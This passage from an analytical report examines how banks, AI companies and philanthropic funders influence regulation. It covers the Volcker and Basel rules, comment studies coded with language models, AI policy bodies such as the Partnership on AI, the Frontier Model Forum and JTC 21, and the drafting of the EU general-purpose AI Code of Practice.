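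The figures measure how often organizations attended meetings more than how many meetings took place. Four unions met officials from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, on the same day in October 2010, and Krawiec's tally counts this as four meetings. The same must apply to banks, since 27 financial institutions attended one trade association's meeting with the SEC. Group meetings were common on both sides, but the public interest side had almost no other kind. The head of Goldman Sachs, by contrast, met the SEC's chairman with only two of her senior staff present.

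Before drafting the rule, regulators asked for views and received about 8,000 letters, 91% of which were versions of one form letter from a coalition of campaign groups. The 515 letters that individuals wrote themselves averaged 86 words. Many of the writers were furious with the banks, but hardly any suggested how to define a banned trade. The main securities industry association sent 19,500 words of legal argument and data.

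Krawiec had expected parts of the industry to disagree. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict rule, but they worried about losing the banks as investors and asked for a narrow one. Large institutional investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest at their banks, mostly stayed away. Regulators therefore heard little disagreement from people who understood the subject. Krawiec's data show who was in a position to influence the final rule, but they stop before it was issued, and she does not claim that the banks got what they wanted.

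### Why Lall and Young disagree about the Basel rules

International bank rules have a longer history of consultation, and two researchers who studied the same negotiations reached different conclusions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, agrees on standards for bank capital, which is money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks usually want to hold less capital because holding more tends to reduce their return to shareholders. The Committee revised its standards in the Basel II accord of 2004 and again in Basel III after the 2008 crisis.

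According to *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012), the Basel Committee began Basel II to make the financial system more stable but abandoned the accord before it was fully in force. Lall argues that Basel III also fell far short of its creators' aims. He blames regulatory capture by large international banks, whose close contacts with the Committee let them make their case before smaller banks and other interests knew what was under discussion. He had already predicted Basel III's failure in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (2009).

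*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young 2012) uses archives and interviews with people who took part in Basel II to trace whether the banks got what they lobbied for. The banks had excellent access to the Basel Committee, but their lobbying often failed. In *Policy takers or policy makers?*, Young concludes that financial industry groups sometimes shape policy, though less than many accounts suggest.

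The two men disagree partly because they measure influence differently. Comparing an accord with its stated aims tends to overstate banks' influence, because a disappointing result is put down to lobbying even if the real cause was a dispute between governments protecting their own banks. Counting how many requests were granted can understate it, because a bank that asks for ten things and gets only the one worth billions will look like a poor lobbyist.

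Banks got only part of what they wanted from Basel II. Large banks won the right to use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, which could greatly reduce the capital they needed. They also wanted regulators to accept their full models of credit risk, but the Committee refused and kept its own formula. Basel III is also hard to call a clear victory for the banks, since it raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a 2.5% buffer. Lall can reply that this was still too little to make banks safe. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what the rule should have been, and regulators can set inadequate rules without being influenced by banks.

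Young's approach is the better test of whether lobbying worked, because it ties each outcome to a request. Lall's better accounts for the large differences in value between requests, and for the possibility that the most useful ones come early and leave little trace. Together, their work supports the view that banks won some valuable concessions, but does not show that they controlled the Committee.

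### Language models as coders

Yackee and Yackee worked with fewer than 2,000 comments. Language models have since let researchers code many more, and the results are less uniform than those in the older literature.

*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of business influence. It covers more than 6,600 letters on 25 SEC rules about corporate governance, the arrangements by which shareholders oversee managers. A language model classified each letter as for or against more freedom for managers, and 96% of the letters from listed companies were for it, compared with 23% of those from institutional investors. Du and colleagues then identified the letters the SEC cited when explaining each important change to a rule, and checked whether the change matched what each letter's writer had requested. This let them see whether the SEC had agreed with a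 company, which the similarity scores used by Bertrand and colleagues could not show.

Listed companies won more favourable changes with their letters than academics did, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the SEC cited the companies' letters 69% more often. The gap remained when Du and colleagues controlled for the length and sophistication of the letters. They suspect that the SEC gives extra weight to companies that can afford to sue.

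If the SEC had proposed strict rules while planning to relax them and cite company letters as cover, investors would have expected the retreat, Du and colleagues argue. But when a company's letter had helped win more freedom for managers, its shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market in the three days around the final rule. Shares in other companies that had written such letters rose by about as much. This is good evidence that the changes surprised investors, and that managers may have been lobbying against their own shareholders' interests. It is weaker evidence about who persuaded the SEC, which could have changed its mind for its own reasons and still surprised the market.

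Fan and Yao are more sceptical about comments in general. They extracted 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 EPA rulemakings and used a language model to match them with comments. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that drew five or more comments and 51.5% of the rest. The gap may exist because heavily debated rules change more throughout. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Obligations that someone opposed were no more likely to change than those that someone supported.

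Commenters had addressed only 684 of the obligations, while the EPA revised about 6,300, so close to nine in ten revisions must have happened without a matched comment. The true share of revisions without a comment is probably lower, because more than half of the comments the EPA receives consist only of an attached file, a format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only a sample of these. Still, officials, courts and the White House evidently cause many changes that someone simply comparing drafts could attribute to commenters.

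An agency may cite a comment without changing the rule in response. Fan and Yao report that Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found no responsive change in the text for roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments.

The largest dataset is in *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which covers 42.3 million comments and 44 agencies. Language models matched comments with the provisions they discussed and judged that agencies had adopted wording from 11% of the comments matched to provisions they modified and 26% of those matched to provisions they added. Human reviewers agreed with 80% of the adopted-wording labels they checked. These rates leave out comments on provisions that agencies kept unchanged or deleted, so they overstate the chance that any given comment will end up in a rule. They also measure similarity between a comment and a rule,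 so the problem of the hospital association arises again.

Even the amount of change is uncertain. Leahey (2026) finds that only one-third of proposed regulatory obligations survive to the final rule, while Spangher and colleagues put the share of provisions that survive at 57%. The estimates also depend on method. Fan and Yao found that the EPA had modified 27% of obligations if a clause moved to another section counted as the same clause, and 62% if it did not. Differences between groups of commenters are more reliable than these totals, provided that the software makes the same mistakes for every group.

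### When industry input succeeds

Companies seem to do best when they get involved early. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters. Regulated firms dominated the informal meetings with officials and sent most of the detailed comments. The Volcker logs fit this pattern. But early influence has been harder to observe than early access, because agencies rarely release what they wrote before those meetings.

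Companies are more likely to influence a rule when they agree with one another. Krawiec cites research by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee that found early lobbying measurably affected final rules when the lobbyists largely agreed. In the SEC study, company letters were more influential when they closely resembled those of trade associations or law firms. Support from different kinds of organisations may help even more. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to comments from coalitions of diverse organisations. British American Tobacco sought a similarly broad alliance when it recruited drug, oil and food companies to its campaign for "better regulation".

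The number of opponents matters too, as the OMB meetings suggest, and so does the attention a rule attracts. Krawiec reports another finding by Susan Webb Yackee, that interest groups have less influence on a final rule when Congress gives it more attention. Publicity does not always help the public interest side, however. According to Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, coalitions succeed more often when they bring in more members of Congress, but those members mostly side with business-led coalitions. The Volcker Rule attracted plenty of public attention, and the banks still had nearly all the meetings.

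Technical subjects favour commenters with data and lawyers. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry comments were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority. Agencies are under pressure to answer both kinds of comment. Individuals spread their comments over many concerns. However, the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies gave their most detailed replies to legal objections but rarely changed policy because of them. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for changes of substance succeeded much less often.

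Expertise may also influence rules partly by implying a threat to sue. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, coded comments on important financial rules by hand and found that most only gave information and few threatened to go to court. This seems to count against the idea that the SEC listens to companies because they might sue, but a regulator that has lost to business groups in court knows the risk even when comments don't mention it.

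These conditions tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. A technical rule about bank capital attracts little public attention, so few opponents take part, and the banks that understand it can agree among themselves before anyone else has read the proposal. Haeder and Yackee could separate the effect of the number of lobbyists from the effects of a rule's length and economic importance, but nobody has compared rules that differ in only one of these conditions.

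## Who pays for outside advice on AI policy?

Model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the market, pay for a large part of the outside advice on AI policy. Charitable foundations pay for much of the rest, and the EU subsidises a few consumer, union and small-business groups. Most advisory bodies publish something about their funding, but few have a long record to study because AI policy is young, and nobody seems to have published a total.

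Readers can still check what each body discloses, who sets its agenda, and whether it has ever published anything that hurt a major funder's interests. The last check is useful only if the funder has a stake in the subject, because a report criticizing a product that no funder sells hurts none of them.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is the best-known attempt to put AI companies and their critics into one organisation. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its more than 100 partners now include OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It publishes guidance, mostly for companies and sometimes for governments.

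According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, corporate gifts pay for its general costs. Each corporate partner makes a yearly contribution. A company cannot tie its main gift to a project or receive a service in return. The bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude.

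Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropic funders supplied 47%, according to its annual review. The review doesn't give the amounts, and refers readers to tax returns for earlier years. An organisation that gets half its income from companies cannot afford to lose most of them, whatever the terms of each gift.

In 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI after about a year. In its resignation letter, quoted in VentureBeat (2020), Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of its member companies. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that governments could use for mass surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the Partnership's founders, were selling facial recognition. The Partnership had published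 an explainer on the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the group's projects had been running for only two years. She said the work had already led companies to make some "incremental choices", such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a competition to detect deepfakes. She would not name the companies that had taken part in its work on fairness and transparency. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

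Company money need not explain the silence. The ACLU and other partners were campaigning for bans on a product that Amazon and Microsoft sold, and an organisation that works by agreement could hardly have taken a side. But the result was the same as if the sellers had held a veto. (Amazon and Microsoft did suspend sales to the police that June, during nationwide protests.)

The Partnership has taken firm positions on other subjects. It opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, but none of its founders is known mainly for selling such algorithms. Lyons acknowledged that it had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. The week before, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, four of the six founders, were monopolies. The Partnership did have a project on sharing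 the gains from AI more widely, a less confrontational approach to the same subject.

In 2025, the Partnership's work dealt more directly with its funders' conduct. One report argued that companies' disclosures about AI mostly ignore its effects on workers, and another examined how well model providers document the impact of their models after release. In both, the Partnership asked its funders to do more, though it cannot make them. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely reveals which members contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders usually cannot tell who argued for what.

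### CERRE

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank founded in 2010, brings companies together with the regulators that supervise them and gives both the same rights. According to its policy on transparency and independence, membership fees made up 46% of its revenue in 2024, and contributions to research projects made up the other 54%. Regulators may not sponsor projects, so the project money comes from companies and public institutions. Fees depend on the type and size of the member, but CERRE's membership brochure doesn't list the amounts.

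Some similar think tanks disclose more about how much they receive. Bruegel, also in Brussels, charges every corporate member €50,000 a year. The Centre for European Reform (CER) groups its donors into bands by amount. Its *Corporate members* list places Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in the higher band and includes two anonymous smaller donors.

CERRE's members can suggest research projects, comment on the scope of proposed ones, and join a project's steering committee. Committee members can supply data, comment on drafts and speak at the launch. CERRE also invites its members to off-the-record meals and round tables with ministers and European commissioners. The brochure stresses that all this happens "in the pre-legislative phase". The American research suggests that outsiders have the best chance of affecting a rule at that stage.

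The academics who write the papers must consider the sponsors' comments but have the final say, and another academic reviews each paper. CERRE names the sponsors and the organisations on the steering committee in every publication. According to the policy on its website, sponsors and authors communicate only through CERRE staff, but its brochure offers steering committee members the chance to "engage directly with the academic authors". Both could be true if staff arrange and attend the meetings.

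CERRE's *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025) is its main project on the EU's AI law, and began with two papers. In one, the law professor Pierre Larouche stressed that the Commission must properly assess the technical standards and codes of practice that others draft for it. In the other, Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, discussed high-risk AI systems, the permitted uses of AI that the Act regulates most strictly, such as those in education or the workplace. He recommended monitoring risks after a system goes on sale, and suggested judging whether it is accurate enough by comparing it with human accuracy and the best available technology.

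Neither paper reads as if it were written to argue for a company's interests. Monitoring costs money, and companies that help write the standards would gain nothing from a stricter check on them. The human benchmark could help or hurt a provider, depending on how well people do the task. For example, if recruiters are bad at sorting job applications, a poor program could pass.

Membership may matter more for the agenda. CERRE invites civil society groups to its events, but its members are companies, public institutions, regulators and academic centres. Companies and regulators both want to know how to apply the Act with the least trouble, and the forum addresses that. A civil society group that thought the Act should have banned more could not propose a project as a member.

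### The Frontier Model Forum

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives oversee it, according to its *Our mission* page. The Forum does not claim to balance interests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its board now also has directors from Amazon and Meta. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, at scale, so critics who cannot do this are excluded even if they are willing to pay.

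The Frontier Model Forum's revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which does not show how much each company paid. The Forum says it does no lobbying, but most of its six directors work on policy for their companies, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. It also helps develop safety standards, and at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 it hosted an event on aligning them internationally.

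The Forum's members set its agenda, and they have chosen to focus on severe threats to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. None of its four workstreams deals with discrimination, jobs or copyright. The companies have a fair reason for this focus, since they test their models for dangerous abilities and know things about the results that outsiders don't. It also keeps the Forum away from most of the complaints that customers, artists and workers have about its members.

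The Forum's advice sometimes concerns its members' own obligations. In March 2025 it proposed making some results of biological safety tests public, sharing others only with a trusted circle of experts, and keeping the rest private. Some secrecy can be justified, because a detailed result might help somebody make a weapon. But the proposal reflects the thinking of the companies whose results would stay private, and an official who adopted it would be letting them set the rules for what they disclose.

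The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for outside research, is the Forum's strongest claim to have acted against its members' interests. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity group, for the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. The companies helped pay for a test that can embarrass them if their models score high.

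At the time, an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund, rather than the company-run Forum. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The first round of grants almost certainly funded the virology test, because the Forum described the test as complete in December 2025, a month after awarding the second round. The second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, and what they publish will be better evidence of whether an association of AI companies will pay for research that embarrasses its members.

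### The committee that writes the EU's AI standards

CERRE and the Frontier Model Forum can only advise, but a European committee called JTC 21 has more power. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that develop European standards, set it up in 2021, and the Commission has asked them for standards that spell out the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the Commission approves a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Act does not define how much bias in a system is too much, for example, so the checks in the standard matter a great deal.

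To reach the committee, a company pays a membership fee to a national standards body and can then ask to join that country's delegation, as Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explains in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, then realising that they all had the same manager. Consultants do not have to name their clients publicly.

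CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so the campaigners searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part.

| Where they work | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not classified | 29 | 20% |

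The 55% in the campaigners' headline findings combines companies and consultancies. The sample is incomplete, and people who advertise their committee work online may differ from those who don't. But in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the membership at more than 200 and agreed that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It regarded this as normal for technical documents that companies will have to use.

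A year later, in February 2026, the European Commission gave a different figure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that a group within the committee had launched in March 2025, which showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Companies alone account for 38% of the campaigners' sample, so if the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, 62% would have been outside industry, and both sides would have been right by their own definitions. A consultant's independence depends on who is paying, which the committee does not require anyone to disclose. The Commission cannot determine who is independent either, because the membership list shows only which national body appointed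 each expert.

The EU pays for some of the opposition. On average, it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. This money covers their work on all standards, not just those for AI. The four groups have no votes on the committee, but some have real influence over drafting. Small Business Standards, for example, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

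In the best-documented dispute, the large companies did not get what they wanted. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committees, American technology firms pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard edited by a Microsoft employee, as its quality management standard. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it covers risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some of the people the campaigners interviewed suspected that the delay suited the companies.

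Microsoft also hosted a plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission answered that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that the plenary after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. A free meeting room is unlikely to have changed anyone's vote, and Microsoft, which regularly leads the German, British and Irish delegations, has little need for the extra goodwill.

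Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the committee's secrecy. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026), but announced two days later that she wanted the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

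### Grants to think tanks

AI companies also pay for advice that appears under other organisations' names. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI chose 14 projects to share $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and organisations in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. The American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will jointly study disruption to the American workforce. The Progressive Policy Institute will design a system of benefits that belong to the person.

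That averages about $71,000 in cash per project, which would not sustain an institution of any size. The political spread also makes it unlikely that OpenAI was looking for a single ideology. Its influence lies in its choice of subject, since it asked for ideas on the economic and social disruption that AI may cause and on how to share the gains. Projects like the new benefits system are mostly about what governments should do once the technology has arrived. The call would have been a poor fit for a think tank that wanted to study the legal liability of model providers. The recipients can still reach conclusions that are awkward for OpenAI, and one test is whether any of them recommends a tax or duty that would cost it money.

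In Brussels the sums are larger and the research is closer to the companies' legislative aims. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, describes the pattern. The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. While the EU was debating the AI Act, the center claimed that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

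ITIF told SOMO that it was false to suggest the companies' support had changed its conclusions, and that it had criticised large technology firms and backed reforms they disliked. SOMO did not really dispute ITIF's sincerity. It argued that companies pick organisations whose analysis will help them, so the combined effect of the funding is one-sided even if every author is sincere. This is the selection explanation, and it is compatible with ITIF's reply.

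Grants can also give funders access to policymakers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, receives funding from Apple. In September 2021, it invited the European commissioner for justice to an off-the-record dinner discussion with the company. EU legislators were then negotiating the Digital Markets Act, a competition law aimed at the largest technology platforms. The think tank confirmed the dinner to SOMO and said it aimed to bring policymakers, industry leaders and experts together.

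### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's work on a child safety law in California was partly public and partly hidden. The public part began on 9 January 2026, when OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, announced that they would merge their rival ballot proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

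The measure would have required OpenAI and other companies to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation, stop advertising aimed at children and undergo annual independent safety audits, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. KQED, a public broadcaster, also reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, which the governor vetoed. But in March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and others asked OpenAI to withdraw the new measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were by then suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers.

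The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition wrote to child safety organisations across the country asking them to endorse a set of policy proposals. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and the company funded it, and that several organisers told the San Francisco Standard they had no idea OpenAI was behind it. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out. One organiser called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading" but did not say that anyone had lied. Another advocate, Josh Golin of Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role and declined to join.

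OpenAI pledged $10 million to advance the measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. That is ten times the cash that the 14 think tank projects will share.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a statement from June, OpenAI condemned astroturfing, the practice of passing off a sponsored campaign as a grassroots one. It wrote that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent, and that OpenAI would make its own case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". The statement does not mention the coalition, but it addresses Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have supported. OpenAI said that they did so in a personal capacity and that it does not direct the group. In August, OpenAI (2026) followed its stated policy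 by writing to the governor under its own name to support SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots.

The endorsers were busy people answering an email from a group with a reassuring name, and OpenAI's role was the fact most likely to change their answer. OpenAI could point out that a search for the measure's name would have turned up the January announcement. The endorsers' signatures then signalled to legislators that independent child safety groups agreed with the proposals.

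The Connected Commerce Council, a group funded by Google, sent members of the European Parliament advice on how to vote on the Digital Markets Act, with a list of small businesses as signatories. Most of the businesses that journalists contacted could not remember signing. The council told SOMO that its website discloses the partnership with Google. Disclosure on a website is enough for a researcher who looks for it, but it does little to inform legislators who receive such a letter or business owners whose names are on it.

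### Philanthropic money

The most prominent philanthropic funder of work on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It manages the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, also funds this work. Both organizations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many of its followers think AI could kill very large numbers of people.

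Some of this money pays for job placements rather than papers. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has funded fellows working on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) examined a similar scheme for journalists. Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute support the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed early-career reporters at outlets including NBC News, Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times.

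OpenAI drew attention to the scheme after NBC News reported that the company had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the non-profits it covered. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which added a note about the connection.

Investors, technologists and political allies who want fewer limits on AI have criticized these funders. They say the foundations start from the belief that AI may be catastrophic, pay people who are likely to share it, and place them where they can decide what a senator reads or what a newspaper covers. They believe Democratic staff in Congress and the Biden administration took on the foundations' priorities, at times without knowing it. They also suspect a commercial motive, because Open Philanthropy has ties to Anthropic, a model provider that presents itself as more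 cautious than its rivals.

The funders reply that they do not control what fellows do. Cillian Crosson, who runs the Tarbell Center, told Semafor that the center keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Staff at several host newsrooms confirmed that their own editors supervise the fellows. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said her organisation had no part in coverage decisions. She described its view that AI could speed up science and growth but also pose "unprecedented risks" as common sense that leaders of all parties share.

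The firewall addresses the charge that funders dictate content, which is the easiest charge to check. The critics' stronger argument is that funders influence which subjects get attention. A foundation that pays for reporters on advanced AI will get more reporting on advanced AI, whoever edits it. SOMO applied the same reasoning to Google and Apple. A foundation that pays part of a Senate office's wages is also closer to lawmaking than a company with a seat on a CEPS task force, and voters who write to the senator will rarely know about the funding. The main difference is that a foundation gains no revenue when its advice succeeds, but sincere belief can distort an agenda as effectively as commercial interest.

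Like the child safety coalition, NBC did not disclose the money at first. It told its readers only after a complaint. Unlike the coalition's endorsers, though, NBC's editors knew who was paying. The fellows have also written pieces their funders might not have chosen. Tani, who thinks editors should be warier of such arrangements, credits them with scoops and says some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor itself briefly had a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work. Nobody seems to have compared the fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same desk, or the work of a Senate office before and after a fellow arrived, so the charge that their work tilts towards catastrophe is based on who holds the posts.

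Funding sources also support the critics' account less well than the critics suggest. Philanthropic funders supplied nearly half of the Partnership on AI's income in 2025, and that year it focused on workers, discrimination, synthetic media and corporate disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum gets its money from company fees and works almost entirely on catastrophic risks. Without foundation money, officials would still hear from AI companies about the risk that their models could help people make engineered viruses.

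## How did the EU's code for general-purpose AI change in drafting?

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI left records like those that make American rulemaking easy to study. The drafters released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, and campaigners have obtained some of the companies' private requests for changes. Nobody paid a fee to take part, so the case can't show how paying for a seat affects policy. But the companies that would have to follow the Code could talk to its drafters in ways that other participants could not. Company money was involved only through the contractors that helped run the process.

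### What the Code does

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and keep them secure. The Act states these duties briefly and leaves the detail to the Code. In a briefing for the European Parliament, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) count 40 measures in the final version.

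Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show compliance until European technical standards are ready. Those that don't sign must convince the Commission by other means, as CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* explains. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect this to take much more work because a company must prove that its own methods are equally effective. The Code is therefore the easiest way to comply with the law, and companies benefit whenever a measure is removed from it.

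The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed 13 outside experts to write the code. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk (assessment, technical safeguards and company governance). The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and the other experts write that the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests".

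Most accounts put the number of participants at about 1,000, though Marcelin and Apraxine give nearly 1,400 for the first round. Participants included companies, academics, campaigners, publishers and officials, and some fit more than one of these categories. According to its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the Partnership on AI took part. The Partnership gets about half its income from AI companies.

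### Who could speak to the drafters

Everyone could comment in writing. The third draft reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

It was harder to talk to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Both are campaign groups, and most of the participants they quote are from civil society. But the third draft supports their main point, that model providers had privileged access, since it lists "provider workshops" among the key features of the process. A little over 30 model providers were invited to these workshops, where they could talk to the chairs directly. Fifteen were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

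The other 350 or so organisations attended plenaries and working groups. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, a polling tool, and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Insiders said officials sometimes avoided the controversial ones. During meetings, participants could not unmute or write in a chat, only react with emojis. Some had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops, but insiders said they never did.

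There was no full list of individual participants either. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names that appeared on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said officials told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible.

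Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati write that, near the end of drafting, a few leading American companies also had bilateral meetings and saw the latest text when nobody else could. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted a strong Code. In their article, they do not name the companies or describe what the companies asked for.

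Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber providers, by roughly ten to one. But the 13 experts did not put measures to a vote, so numbers mattered less than the chance to explain a problem and answer follow-up questions, and providers had more of those chances.

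The Commission denied favouring anyone. A spokesperson told Euronews that all participants had engaged "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with holding workshops only for providers. A better defence is that the law allows different treatment. Article 56 of the Act, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The chairs also needed information about the models that only providers had, which is the usual reason for consulting companies.

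Written comments fell between the second and third drafts. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher in Florence, asked the Commission for its files in December 2025, and his correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, gives approximate totals. Responses to the general feedback form fell from 229 to 158, and responses to the form for the working group on risk assessment fell from 150 to 107, a drop of about 30% in each case. Small organisations, many with one or two people following the whole process, may have run out of time or hope, but the totals do not separate their responses from those of companies.

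### The list of systemic risks

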